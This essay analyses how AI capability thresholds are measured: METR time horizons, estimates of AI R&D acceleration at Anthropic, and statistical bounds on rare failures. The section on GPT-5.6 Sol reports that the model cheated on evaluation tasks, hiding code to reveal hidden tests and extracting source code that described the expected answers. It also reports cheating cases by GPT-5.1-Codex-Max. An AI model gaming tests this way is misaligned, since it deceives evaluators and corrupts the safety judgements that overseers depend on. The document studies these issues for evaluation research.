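METR considers the choice of tasks more important than any of these analysis choices. In the March note, METR points out that about 230 tasks have to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, so a horizon depends heavily on which kinds of work happen to be common at a given length. The bootstrap intervals already reflect this uncertainty and often extend by a factor of two in each direction. Most of the variants fall within these intervals, but the lowest combination in the table for Opus 4.6, 5 hours 9 minutes, is just below the lower end of the model's interval, 5.3 hours.

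Most variants stay inside the interval, which is reassuring about METR's broad account of AI progress but much less so about a pass-fail verdict. The interval for Opus 4.6 contains every threshold from 6 to 60 hours, so an estimate can stay inside it and still cross the threshold used for the verdict. The interval also reflects only sampling uncertainty, not the choice of method.

A model's estimated time horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it. When METR replaced its first suite of 170 tasks with Time Horizon 1.1, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. If a model had to stay below three hours to pass, GPT-5 would have passed on the old suite and failed on the new one. No single conversion factor could have adjusted the threshold for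 the new suite, because the two estimates moved in opposite directions. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and it accepts that this slightly changes the quantity it is estimating.

The bootstrap does not account for different ways of defining human time. METR says that using the arithmetic instead of the geometric mean of several people's times would lengthen the average task by about 25%. Treating a person's failed eight-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than eight hours would lengthen tasks further. Timing elite engineers would shorten them. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed an exceedingly small and biased sample of people. For a threshold, using one convention consistently matters more than which one METR chose. If security experts say that a dangerous step takes 10 hours, they probably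 have in mind someone who knows the systems involved. The people METR times have little context for each task and so take longer, which means the experts' 10 hours might be 15 or 20 on METR's scale.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that even a perfectly measured horizon on self-contained tasks that software can score would mislead. He reports that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Real work is messier than METR's tasks, so its horizon is a different quantity, and a low value for it does not make METR's value wrong. But because the quantities differ, a threshold derived from real-world harm may be too low when an evaluator compares it with a benchmark horizon.

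Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the horizons themselves, because a task suite that is unusually easy for one model tends to be easy for the others too. This favours thresholds of the form "as capable as that earlier model". But a METR researcher sees little point in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

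The estimates for Opus 4.6 differ by a little more than a factor of two. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested before its release, the estimate changes by a factor of more than 20 depending only on how cheating is scored. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids as cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

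| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Discard | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Count as successes | more than 270 h | none given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Both 71 and 270 hours are far longer than the longest task in the suite, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

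Whether the three figures estimate one quantity depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Taken literally, they measure different things. The lowest measures how long a task the model completes by permitted means, given its tendency to cheat. The highest measures how long a task it can get the scoring software to accept. The third, which discards the attempts where the model cheats, reflects its success rate when it happens not to cheat.

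For a judgement about dangerous capability, though, the natural quantity to estimate is how often the model could succeed within the rules, and all three ways of scoring cheats estimate it imperfectly. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task, of which two succeed honestly, three fail honestly and three are cheats. Its success rate is 25% if cheats count as failures, 40% if they are discarded and 62.5% if they count as successes. The 25% figure is correct only if the model could not have completed the task honestly on any of the three attempts where it cheated, and the 62.5% figure only if it could have done so on all three. Leaving sampling noise aside, its honest success rate must therefore lie between the two. The 40% figure is correct only if the model is as likely to cheat on attempts it could have completed honestly as on those it could not. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck,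 40% is too high.

These limits apply to each task's success rate but not necessarily to the horizon, because extra successes on short tasks can lower h. For GPT-5.6 Sol, any such effect was clearly small compared with how much the long tasks raised h.

METR's standard rule makes sense for predicting what a user would get from the model, since a faked result is useless to someone who needs working software. It is less suitable for ruling out a danger. METR believes the cheating rate depends partly on the prompts and exact task wording. If a developer could suppress the cheating with a better prompt, and the model could do some of the tasks it had cheated on honestly, its horizon would rise above 11.3 hours without any new ability. The most direct remedy would be to repeat those tasks with the loopholes closed and measure the honest success rate instead of assuming it.

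METR said that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement, and it based its conclusion about risk on other evidence. OpenAI had shared the model's scores on other benchmarks. Those scores and the long-term trend suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models at software and research tasks. METR concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy.

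This avoids choosing a scoring rule after seeing the results, but it gives the conclusion weaker support. The benchmark scores came from OpenAI, the company whose model METR was judging. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's summary before publication, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. The trend is a reason to expect an ordinary improvement, but it can't show that one occurred. Detecting an unusual jump is one of the main purposes of testing a new model. The argument also works only if the best existing models are on the safe side of the threshold.

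### Would another estimator have changed METR's verdicts?

In November 2025 METR tied its conclusions more closely to time horizons in a report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. The report considers the risks that AI might speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, or might acquire and defend the resources to keep itself running without human help. METR estimated the model's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk improvement on GPT-5, which then had an estimated horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.

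Because these dangers could arise inside a company before any release, METR also projected OpenAI's progress six months ahead. It used the bootstrap to generate many plausible combinations of current horizon and growth rate. It started each projection 60 days in the past, in case OpenAI already had equally capable models in private use. As its worst case, it took the value that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most other ways of extrapolating would give less than 20 hours, and that even 20 hours was less than a model would need to pose either danger. It did not say at what horizon the danger would begin.

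The verdict on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max does not depend on the estimator. METR found 14 cases of cheating among 385 attempts and scored them as failures. Counting them as successes would have raised the horizon to about 3 hours 48 minutes. Removing seven faulty tasks, with cheating still scored as failure, gave 3 hours 28 minutes. Making both changes gave 5 hours 15 minutes, and the upper end of that estimate's interval was 17.4 hours, still below the 20-hour threshold. GPT-5 was just as far from the threshold. Without the faulty tasks, its horizon would have risen by about 28%, to just under 3 hours, and the upper end of its interval on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite is 8 hours.

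The six-month projection is closer to the threshold. METR's worst case is about five times its standard estimate of the current horizon. If the same ratio held for the other estimates, they would imply the following projections.

| Estimator for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Current horizon | Worst case after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 h 42 min | 13 h 25 min |
| Without seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min | about 17 h |
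| Cheating counted as success | 3 h 48 min | about 19 h |
| Both changes | 5 h 15 min | about 26 h |

This calculation is rough. METR would have had to rescore the older models the same way, which might have changed their growth rate. METR also considers the cheating cases unambiguous, so the last two rows are hard to defend as estimates of ability without cheating. Still, the last row exceeds 20 hours. Whether 26 hours would have changed the verdict depends on the level at which METR would start to worry, which the report does not specify.

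METR also had reasons for its verdict that did not depend on the fitted curve. It gave the model five attempts at each of two software projects that would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours, using an early version for some of the attempts, and all ten failed. It had also found that AI agents do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks. But part of its reasoning about reliability did depend on the curve. METR expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter of the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a slope of 1. Three months later, the published 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 was ten times its 80% horizon.

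If METR had adopted 20 hours as a formal threshold, the verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol would have depended on how its cheats were scored by June 2026. The model passes at 11.3 hours, though the interval around that estimate extends to 40, and it fails at 71 or 270. Seven months earlier, the same threshold would have given GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the same verdict under every treatment of its results.

### The November 2026 update

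METR has since extended its tests, and on 20 November it published new capability results with robustness checks and diagnostics for the time horizons (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The new suite has more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

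A working week is about twice the 20 hours that METR had called too little to be dangerous a year earlier, so the 20-hour figure is no longer reassuring about the strongest models. Longer tasks should also reduce the disagreement between curves, because they show where a strong model begins to fail, which otherwise has to be extrapolated. This improvement may be temporary. GPT-6 Astra also came close to the ceiling when other researchers tested it on a separate suite of questions that it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* could place its horizon only between 8 minutes and an hour.

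In one open-ended task, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model can therefore have a time horizon of a week on work that software can check and still be poor at deciding what work to do. A developer whose threshold concerns automated AI research has to say which of these abilities it means before it can use a time horizon to judge whether a model has reached the threshold.

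## How is a doubling of AI progress measured?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their thresholds for automated AI research largely by how fast AI is improving, so testing a model against them requires estimating that speed as well as the model's ability. In April 2026 Anthropic estimated that its models, up to and including Claude Mythos Preview, had been improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, a range that included its threshold of 2. It still passed the model because it believed that its human researchers, not AI, had caused the acceleration.

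### Three definitions of acceleration

Anterola and colleagues compare the wording of the three companies' thresholds, which all concern a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, from April 2026, has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to advance at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research. It must also be plausible that automated research or engineering, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. OpenAI's threshold is a model that causes a generational improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and can sustain that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's threshold, which has no number, is a model whose use has led to AI progress "substantially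 accelerating from historical rates".

Anthropic judged Mythos Preview under version 3.1, which also set the threshold at a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, such as a doubling, for reasons related to automated research. A model could instead cross it by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

Doubling the rate of progress means achieving two years' normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, which together is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. A year at double speed would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Doubling every researcher's output would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

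Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds can amount to the same total gain. A company that progresses at double its old speed for a year ends up 12 months ahead of its old trend. So does a company that progresses at five times its old speed for "several months", if that means three, because it makes 15 months of progress in that time. But the thresholds are not interchangeable. A company that progresses at three times its old speed for a year ends up 24 months ahead, and crosses a twofold threshold without reaching a fivefold one.

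OpenAI and Anthropic also use different baselines. OpenAI's is the rate of progress in 2024, which anyone with the scores can measure. Anthropic's is the rate at which it would now be progressing without AI. Nobody can observe that rate, so in practice Anthropic uses its own past rate. It argues that if overall progress has not accelerated, it can be reasonably sure that AI has not sped up progress. That holds only if progress without AI would have continued at the old pace. For example, research might be getting harder, so that progress without AI would have slowed from 16 index points a year to 8. AI assistance that kept progress at 16 would then have doubled the rate, but the trend line would still look straight.

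### From benchmark scores to a slope ratio

No single benchmark can track several years of progress, because early models score close to zero on a hard test and recent ones score close to 100% on an easy one. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI, which includes private benchmarks. Both use item response theory, a method that exam designers use to compare people who sat different papers. In its common form, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

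1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a determines how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The software chooses the values for all models and benchmarks together, so that the predicted scores come as close as possible to the real ones. A model does not need a score on every benchmark, although its capability is less certain if it has only a few.

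Anthropic's data cover about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public records, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models have scores on both public and internal benchmarks, so the two sets of data are only weakly linked. Most of the benchmarks are also too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score is especially uncertain.

The units of the scale are arbitrary. Anthropic fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 points, and a different choice would not affect the ratio of two slopes. But a ratio of 2 means twice the progress only if a point at the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down. That assumption is built into the formula's curve, and benchmark scores are not enough to test it fully.

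To measure acceleration, Anthropic plots each model's best score against its date and drops any model that did not improve on its predecessors. It then chooses a breakpoint and fits one straight line to the models before it and another to those after it. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one. Anthropic did this three times for Mythos Preview, placing the breakpoint at each of the three preceding models.

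### One jump, four ratios

With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), the slope rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6 (February 2026), it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3. Both calculations use the same benchmark scores. The slope after the breakpoint is more than twice as steep in the second because it covers only two months and depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview.

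Anterola and colleagues used a simpler estimator. They read the scores off Anthropic's graph and drew straight lines between pairs of models. For their baseline they took Claude 3 Opus, at 122 points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 138 points 357 days later, which gives 16.4 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 161. Compared with Opus 4.5, which scored 145, it gained 16 points in 134 days:

16 / 134 × 365 = 43.6 points a year, and 43.6 / 16.4 = 2.66.

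Compared with Opus 4.6, which scored 152, it gained 9 points in 61 days:

9 / 61 × 365 = 53.9 points a year, and 53.9 / 16.4 = 3.29.

They prefer the first result, because their proposed threshold requires at least three months of rapid progress.

Both Anthropic's 1.86 and this 2.66 describe the period from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview. They probably differ because Opus 4.5 scored below the earlier trend. Anterola and colleagues' baseline, extended to November 2025, reaches about 150 points, but Opus 4.5 scored 145. Measured from the trend line instead of from Opus 4.5, the gain up to Mythos Preview is 11 points, and the ratio falls to about 1.8. A two-piece fit whose lines meet at the breakpoint makes roughly that comparison. Some of the 2.66 therefore comes from Anthropic catching up with its own trend.

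| Estimator | Ratio | Threshold of 2 | Threshold of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, breakpoint at Opus 4.5 | 1.86 | pass | pass |
| Anterola and colleagues, from Opus 4.5 | 2.66 | fail | pass |
| Anterola and colleagues, from Opus 4.6 | 3.29 | fail | pass |
| Anthropic, breakpoint at Opus 4.6 | 4.3 | fail | pass |

These verdicts do not depend on the cause of the acceleration. With a threshold of 2, the four estimators disagree, so someone has to decide which one to trust. All four agree with the threshold of 5 that Anterola and colleagues propose, but they would also agree with a threshold of 1.5. Their agreement is not a reason to choose 5, because the distance between a threshold and one model's estimates is unrelated to how much acceleration is dangerous.

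The agreement also doesn't account for errors in the scores. Anthropic later published an interval of about 4 points either way for Mythos 5, a successor with nearly the same score. If Mythos Preview's score was off by as much, the ratio of 2.66 could be anything from 2.0 to 3.3, and the 3.29 anything from 1.8 to 4.8. An error in one score affects the slope more when the period is shorter. A similar error could push Anthropic's 4.3 above 5.

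Even 4 points may be too little. Anthropic calculates its intervals by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. These subsets share most of their benchmarks, so for a simple average, the results would vary only about half as much as they would with entirely new sets. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty. It described the slope ratio as relatively stable when it removed families of benchmarks and groups of models, but wrote in its conclusion that the size of the bend varied significantly with changes to the data and the method.

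### Did AI cause the jump?

Anthropic treats a high slope ratio as a reason to look for the cause, and in the Mythos Preview card it gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled its progress.

Anthropic first interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, who confirmed that they had made them without significant help from the models available at the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the details are sensitive, though it told outside reviewers more. It did not publish how much of the jump these advances explain. The interviews also cannot account for gains that nobody traced to a particular idea, and researchers may underestimate how much routine coding and debugging a model did for them.

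The models that followed are better evidence for Anthropic's view. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the old trend line, but Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after it, was only 1.0 point above the line, and Opus 4.8 was on it. If AI had doubled the overall pace of Anthropic's research, these later models should have benefited too. A jump of 5.8 points equals about five months of ordinary progress, and a single advance used in one model could produce it without lastingly speeding up research. This evidence is limited, though, because both later models were weaker than Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.7 came too soon for Mythos Preview to have helped much with it.

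The wording determines how strong this evidence must be. Under version 3.2, a model that shows a doubling fails if it is plausible that automation was substantially responsible. In July, Anthropic described the condition as acceleration for reasons that "likely relate" to automation. If the interviews left a 30% chance that AI was responsible, a model could fail under the first wording and pass under the second.

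Anthropic's next reason was that the measure is backward-looking. The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects what earlier models contributed to its development, while its own contribution will appear only in later models. This is true, but it hardly supports a pass. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that if weaker models had already sped up research a great deal, a stronger one should speed it up even more. Anterola and colleagues likewise expect a backward-looking measure to cross a threshold late. The timing argument therefore helps Anthropic only if AI did not cause the jump, which the interviews were supposed to establish.

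Anthropic also investigated early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. Each contribution turned out to be real but smaller than staff had first thought, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. These findings are good evidence against a few spectacular discoveries, but much weaker evidence against thousands of small time savings, which nobody would report as a major contribution. Anthropic acknowledges a selection bias, since it followed up the positive claims. Such an investigation can correct overestimates but will not find contributions that staff overlooked.

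### From productivity to progress

The remaining reason relies on a second estimator, which starts from researchers' output. Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them compared with having no AI. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4 times. Anthropic combined this figure with an estimate of how strongly progress responds to researchers' output, and concluded that overall progress was less than twice as fast. It said that doubling the pace of progress this way would require a further tenfold rise in productivity, to roughly 40 times the level without AI.

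Redwood Research's post does the conversion in the open. It assumes that research progress depends on labour and on computing power for experiments:

research speed = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45.

If everyone works four times as fast and computing power stays the same, research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. In this model, about two thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and the rest from larger training runs. Faster staff do not make training runs larger, so the overall speed-up is 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75. To double progress, staff would have to work about five times as fast.

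The result depends heavily on the exponent. The post describes 0.3 and 0.7 as somewhat plausible too. Anthropic did not publish its own value, but in the same model, 40 times the productivity doubles progress if the exponent is about 0.25.

| Exponent for labour | Progress if labour is 4 times as fast | Labour speed-up needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.28 times | 39 times |
| 0.3 | 1.34 times | 21 times |
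| 0.55 | 1.76 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.7 | 2.09 times | 3.7 times |

This estimator's result can also fall on either side of the threshold, because the same survey result of 4 gives a pass with three of these exponents and a fail with the fourth.

Redwood Research also questions what the 4 means. It could mean that the company gains as much from AI as it would from having everyone do four hours' work in one. Or it could mean that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, which is much less impressive if many of them were worth doing only because AI made them quick. Redwood guesses that the first quantity is about 1.55, which its formula converts into progress about 1.2 times as fast. On that estimate, Mythos Preview passes comfortably. Redwood objects to Anthropic's evidence more than to its verdict, because Anthropic published a figure that could imply a radical acceleration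 without explaining what it had asked staff.

Averaging the answers can also overstate how much AI speeds up a company. Suppose AI makes half of the staff 16 times as fast and doesn't help the other half. The geometric mean is 4. But if every project used to need a week from each half, one after the other, it now takes 1 + 1/16 weeks instead of 2, so the company is only 1.9 times as fast. The choice of average can matter as much as the model. *wunan's shortform* quotes a post that reports a median of 2 and a mean of over 3 in an earlier Anthropic survey of heavy users.

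The Mythos Preview survey was an informal opt-in Slack poll with 130 responses. The question included a 1.25-fold improvement as an example, which may have influenced the answers. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report and found that a similar staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because people are poorly calibrated on such questions.

### Numbers that measure something else

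The slope ratio and the converted productivity survey are both estimates of how much AI speeds up progress. Other figures in the debate are proxies. They may rise and fall with that speedup, but there is no agreed way to convert them into it.

Anthropic's survey of 18 people asked whether Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher, and one person thought it could. The survey did not ask about speed, and a model could double the pace of research as an assistant without being able to replace anyone. The survey also measures opinion, so 1 in 18 does not mean a 6% chance that the model qualifies. Anthropic suspected that the number would fall if it discussed the question with respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it did not do so. It also did not ask whether any of the other 17 would have changed their minds in the opposite direction.

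In September 2026 Anthropic published another measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". The share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company based this share on Slack messages and other internal records, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Claude counts as leading a task at AL4, where it can complete most of the work from a high-level prompt under human supervision. At AL3, it does large parts of the work under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

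The index's 26% cannot be reliably converted into a research speedup. If Claude instantly finished 26% of what researchers used to do and the other 74% took as long as before, research would be at most 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. But Claude also speeds up much of the work that it does not lead, which would raise the figure. And if the tasks it leads are mostly extra ones that nobody would have attempted without it, they may not save any time. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months shows that Anthropic's researchers now work very differently, but not how much sooner the next model will arrive.

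Code output has a similar weakness. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR but was giving his own opinion, tried to infer researchers' productivity from how much more code Anthropic produces. As one reader of his post summarised the logic, if researchers used to spend half their time on other work, and useful research needs coding and that other work in fixed proportions, then even instant coding can only double code output. If output more than doubles, one of these assumptions is wrong, possibly because much of the extra code is of little value.

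### From Mythos Preview to November 2026

For several months after Mythos Preview, Anthropic's published scores hardly changed. In July, Anthropic put Mythos 5 at 161.3 and the new Claude Opus 5 at 162.1, with an interval from 158.0 to 167.3. Anthropic recalculates the whole index for each edition, so scores from different editions are only roughly comparable.

Although Opus 5 nominally had the highest score so far, Anthropic regarded it as indistinguishable from Mythos 5 and left it out of the slope ratio. Including it would have made Anthropic's progress look slower. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 5, the index rose 17 points in 242 days, or about 26 points a year, which is only 1.6 times Anterola and colleagues' baseline. The same calculation gave a ratio of 2.66 in April. Anyone looking only at released models could reasonably have concluded that Mythos Preview was a single jump followed by a plateau.

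By then Anthropic also relied on private measures of how much AI was speeding up its research. It reported that AI provided a meaningful speedup, mostly in carrying out engineering work and less in research judgement, but not a sustained doubling.

The estimates rose again in the autumn. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and its card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. On 5 November it published an estimate that the AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was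 higher than the 1.7 because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. Including unreleased models is better for a threshold about a company's speed, because a developer can use its strongest model for research long before it sells access to it.

METR's overall estimate was less precise, putting the acceleration at a factor of about 2, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and progress in the baseline period may have been unusually slow. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed about 80% of it to AI, though it considered that share very uncertain. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence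 that METR had found most informative.

These figures give a rough estimate of the quantity in version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy. If progress is 1.9 times its old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then without AI it would be about 1.18 times the old rate. AI therefore multiplies progress by 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. At the upper end of METR's interval, the result would be about 2.1. The estimate of 1.6 is further below 2 than the 1.9 found by comparing Anthropic with its own past, but it comes from a comparison closer to the one the policy describes.

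METR's findings also bear on Anthropic's arguments from April that AI was unlikely to accelerate progress dramatically unless it could replace many senior researchers or had extreme abilities in a few core areas. Six months later, progress had almost doubled, and Infobae reports that researchers still used the models mainly as assistants. This counts against treating a model's inability to replace researchers as the main evidence that it passes.

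The argument that productivity does not translate directly into progress has held up better. By October, staff who used Anthropic's strongest internal model estimated that it made them 12 times as productive. This converts to progress about 1.6 times as fast with the exponent of 0.25 implied by Anthropic's April figures, and about 2.9 times as fast with Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55. METR's estimate of 1.9 is closer to 1.6. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence, and its estimate covers the whole year, when most of the work was done with weaker models. An exponent of 0.55 would also give 1.9 if the true productivity gain was about 4.7 times instead of 12.

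Observers disagreed about when Anthropic crossed its threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July already had. In its card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published on 9 November, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told investors the next day that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones.

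Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's future research. The distinction matters under a policy that covers expected as well as observed progress. A developer with an estimate of 1.9 and a rising trend can pass based on its measured progress but still fail because of its forecast.

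## What can be concluded from very few events?

Some thresholds concern events that rarely occur in a test, so the estimate depends on few or no events. Suppose a developer requires a model to fail on fewer than 0.8% of prompts, and the model has no failures on 300 test prompts. The observed rate is 0%, but a model with a true rate of 0.5% would also have no failures 22% of the time. The developer therefore needs an upper bound on the true rate. Two standard methods put it at 0.99% and 0.64%, so the model fails under the first and passes under the second.

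### Deriving a bound from no failures

If a model fails each prompt with probability p, independently of the others, it gets through n prompts without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The exact 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If none of n prompts produces a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For 300 prompts, this is 0.99%. When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so p is roughly 3/n. This approximation, known as the rule of three, gives 1% for 300 prompts. If there are some failures, the bound is the rate at which that many or fewer would occur 5% of the time. A single failure in 300 prompts raises it to 1.57%.

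A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results. The analyst then sets the upper bound so that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below it. The Jeffreys prior, a common default, puts extra weight on rates near 0% and 100% and gives a bound of 0.64%. A uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally likely, gives 0.99%.

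| Method | 95% upper bound for 0 failures in 300 | Verdict at 0.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% | pass |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0.64% | pass |
| Wilson | 0.89% | fail |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.99% | fail |
| Exact | 0.99% | fail |

All five methods use the same data to bound the same quantity. The two Bayesian results differ only because the Jeffreys prior puts 5.7% of its probability on rates below 0.8%, while the uniform prior puts 0.8% there. Three hundred trials without a failure are too few to outweigh that difference. The Jeffreys prior is a convention and isn't based on evidence that similar models rarely fail, which would be a good reason to favour low rates. Even with this prior, a small change of convention can reverse the verdict, since the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is 0.83%.

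A model with a true failure rate of exactly 0.8%, the threshold, gets through 300 prompts without a failure 9% of the time. A developer who relies on the Jeffreys bound therefore accepts a 9% chance of wrongly passing such a model. With the exact bound, no model could pass this test, because even zero failures gives an upper bound of 0.99%. The developer could have calculated this before running the test. A passable test would have needed at least 373 prompts, and a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would still fail that test 31% of the time, because a single failure is enough to fail it. With 592 prompts, the developer can allow one failure, which reduces the chance of wrongly failing that model to 12% and still keeps the chance of passing a model at the threshold below 5%.

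### Why the usual error bars fail

When AI researchers report error bars, they mostly use the normal approximation:

estimated rate ± 1.96 × √(estimated rate × (1 − estimated rate) / n).

The usual confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that this interval shrinks to zero width when a model gets every question right or every question wrong. Taken literally, the interval from 300 trials without a failure would prove that the model never fails. A bootstrap has the same problem, since resampling 300 successes can never produce a failure.

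Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of models whose true success rates they knew. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. That figure averages over all success rates from 0% to 100%, and the problem is much worse for rare failures. A model with a true failure rate of 0.2% has a 55% chance of showing no failures in 300 trials, and whenever that happens the interval misses the true rate.

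Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval wider than necessary. They recommend the Wilson interval, which calculates the expected spread separately for each candidate rate, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. Their view is reasonable when the goal is accuracy on average over many benchmarks. For a pass-fail verdict, the error rate at the threshold matters more, and the exact bound is the only one in the table designed to keep false passes at or below 5% whatever the true rate. A model whose failure rate equals the Wilson bound of 0.89% would have a clean run 6.8% of the time.

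### How many clean trials are enough?

By the rule of three, a developer needs about 3/p trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below p. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares such requirements with eight existing test suites, including AdvBench, which has 520 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers.

| True failure rate | Chance of a clean run on 520 prompts | Prompts needed to reduce this chance to 5% |
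|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 59% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 95% | about 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | about 300,000 |

For all but the smallest of the eight suites, a run with no failures is good evidence against a failure rate of 1%. Even the largest, with 2,100 prompts, is too small to rule out a rate of 0.1%. The failure rates in the table are assumptions, not measurements of particular models. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics dates from 1983.

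Telling two low failure rates apart takes more data. Suppose a model fails either 0.1% of the time, which is unacceptable, or 0.05% of the time, which is acceptable. A run of 520 prompts without a failure lowers the odds that the model has the higher rate by only 23%. Reducing those odds to a tenth would take about 4,600 prompts without a failure.

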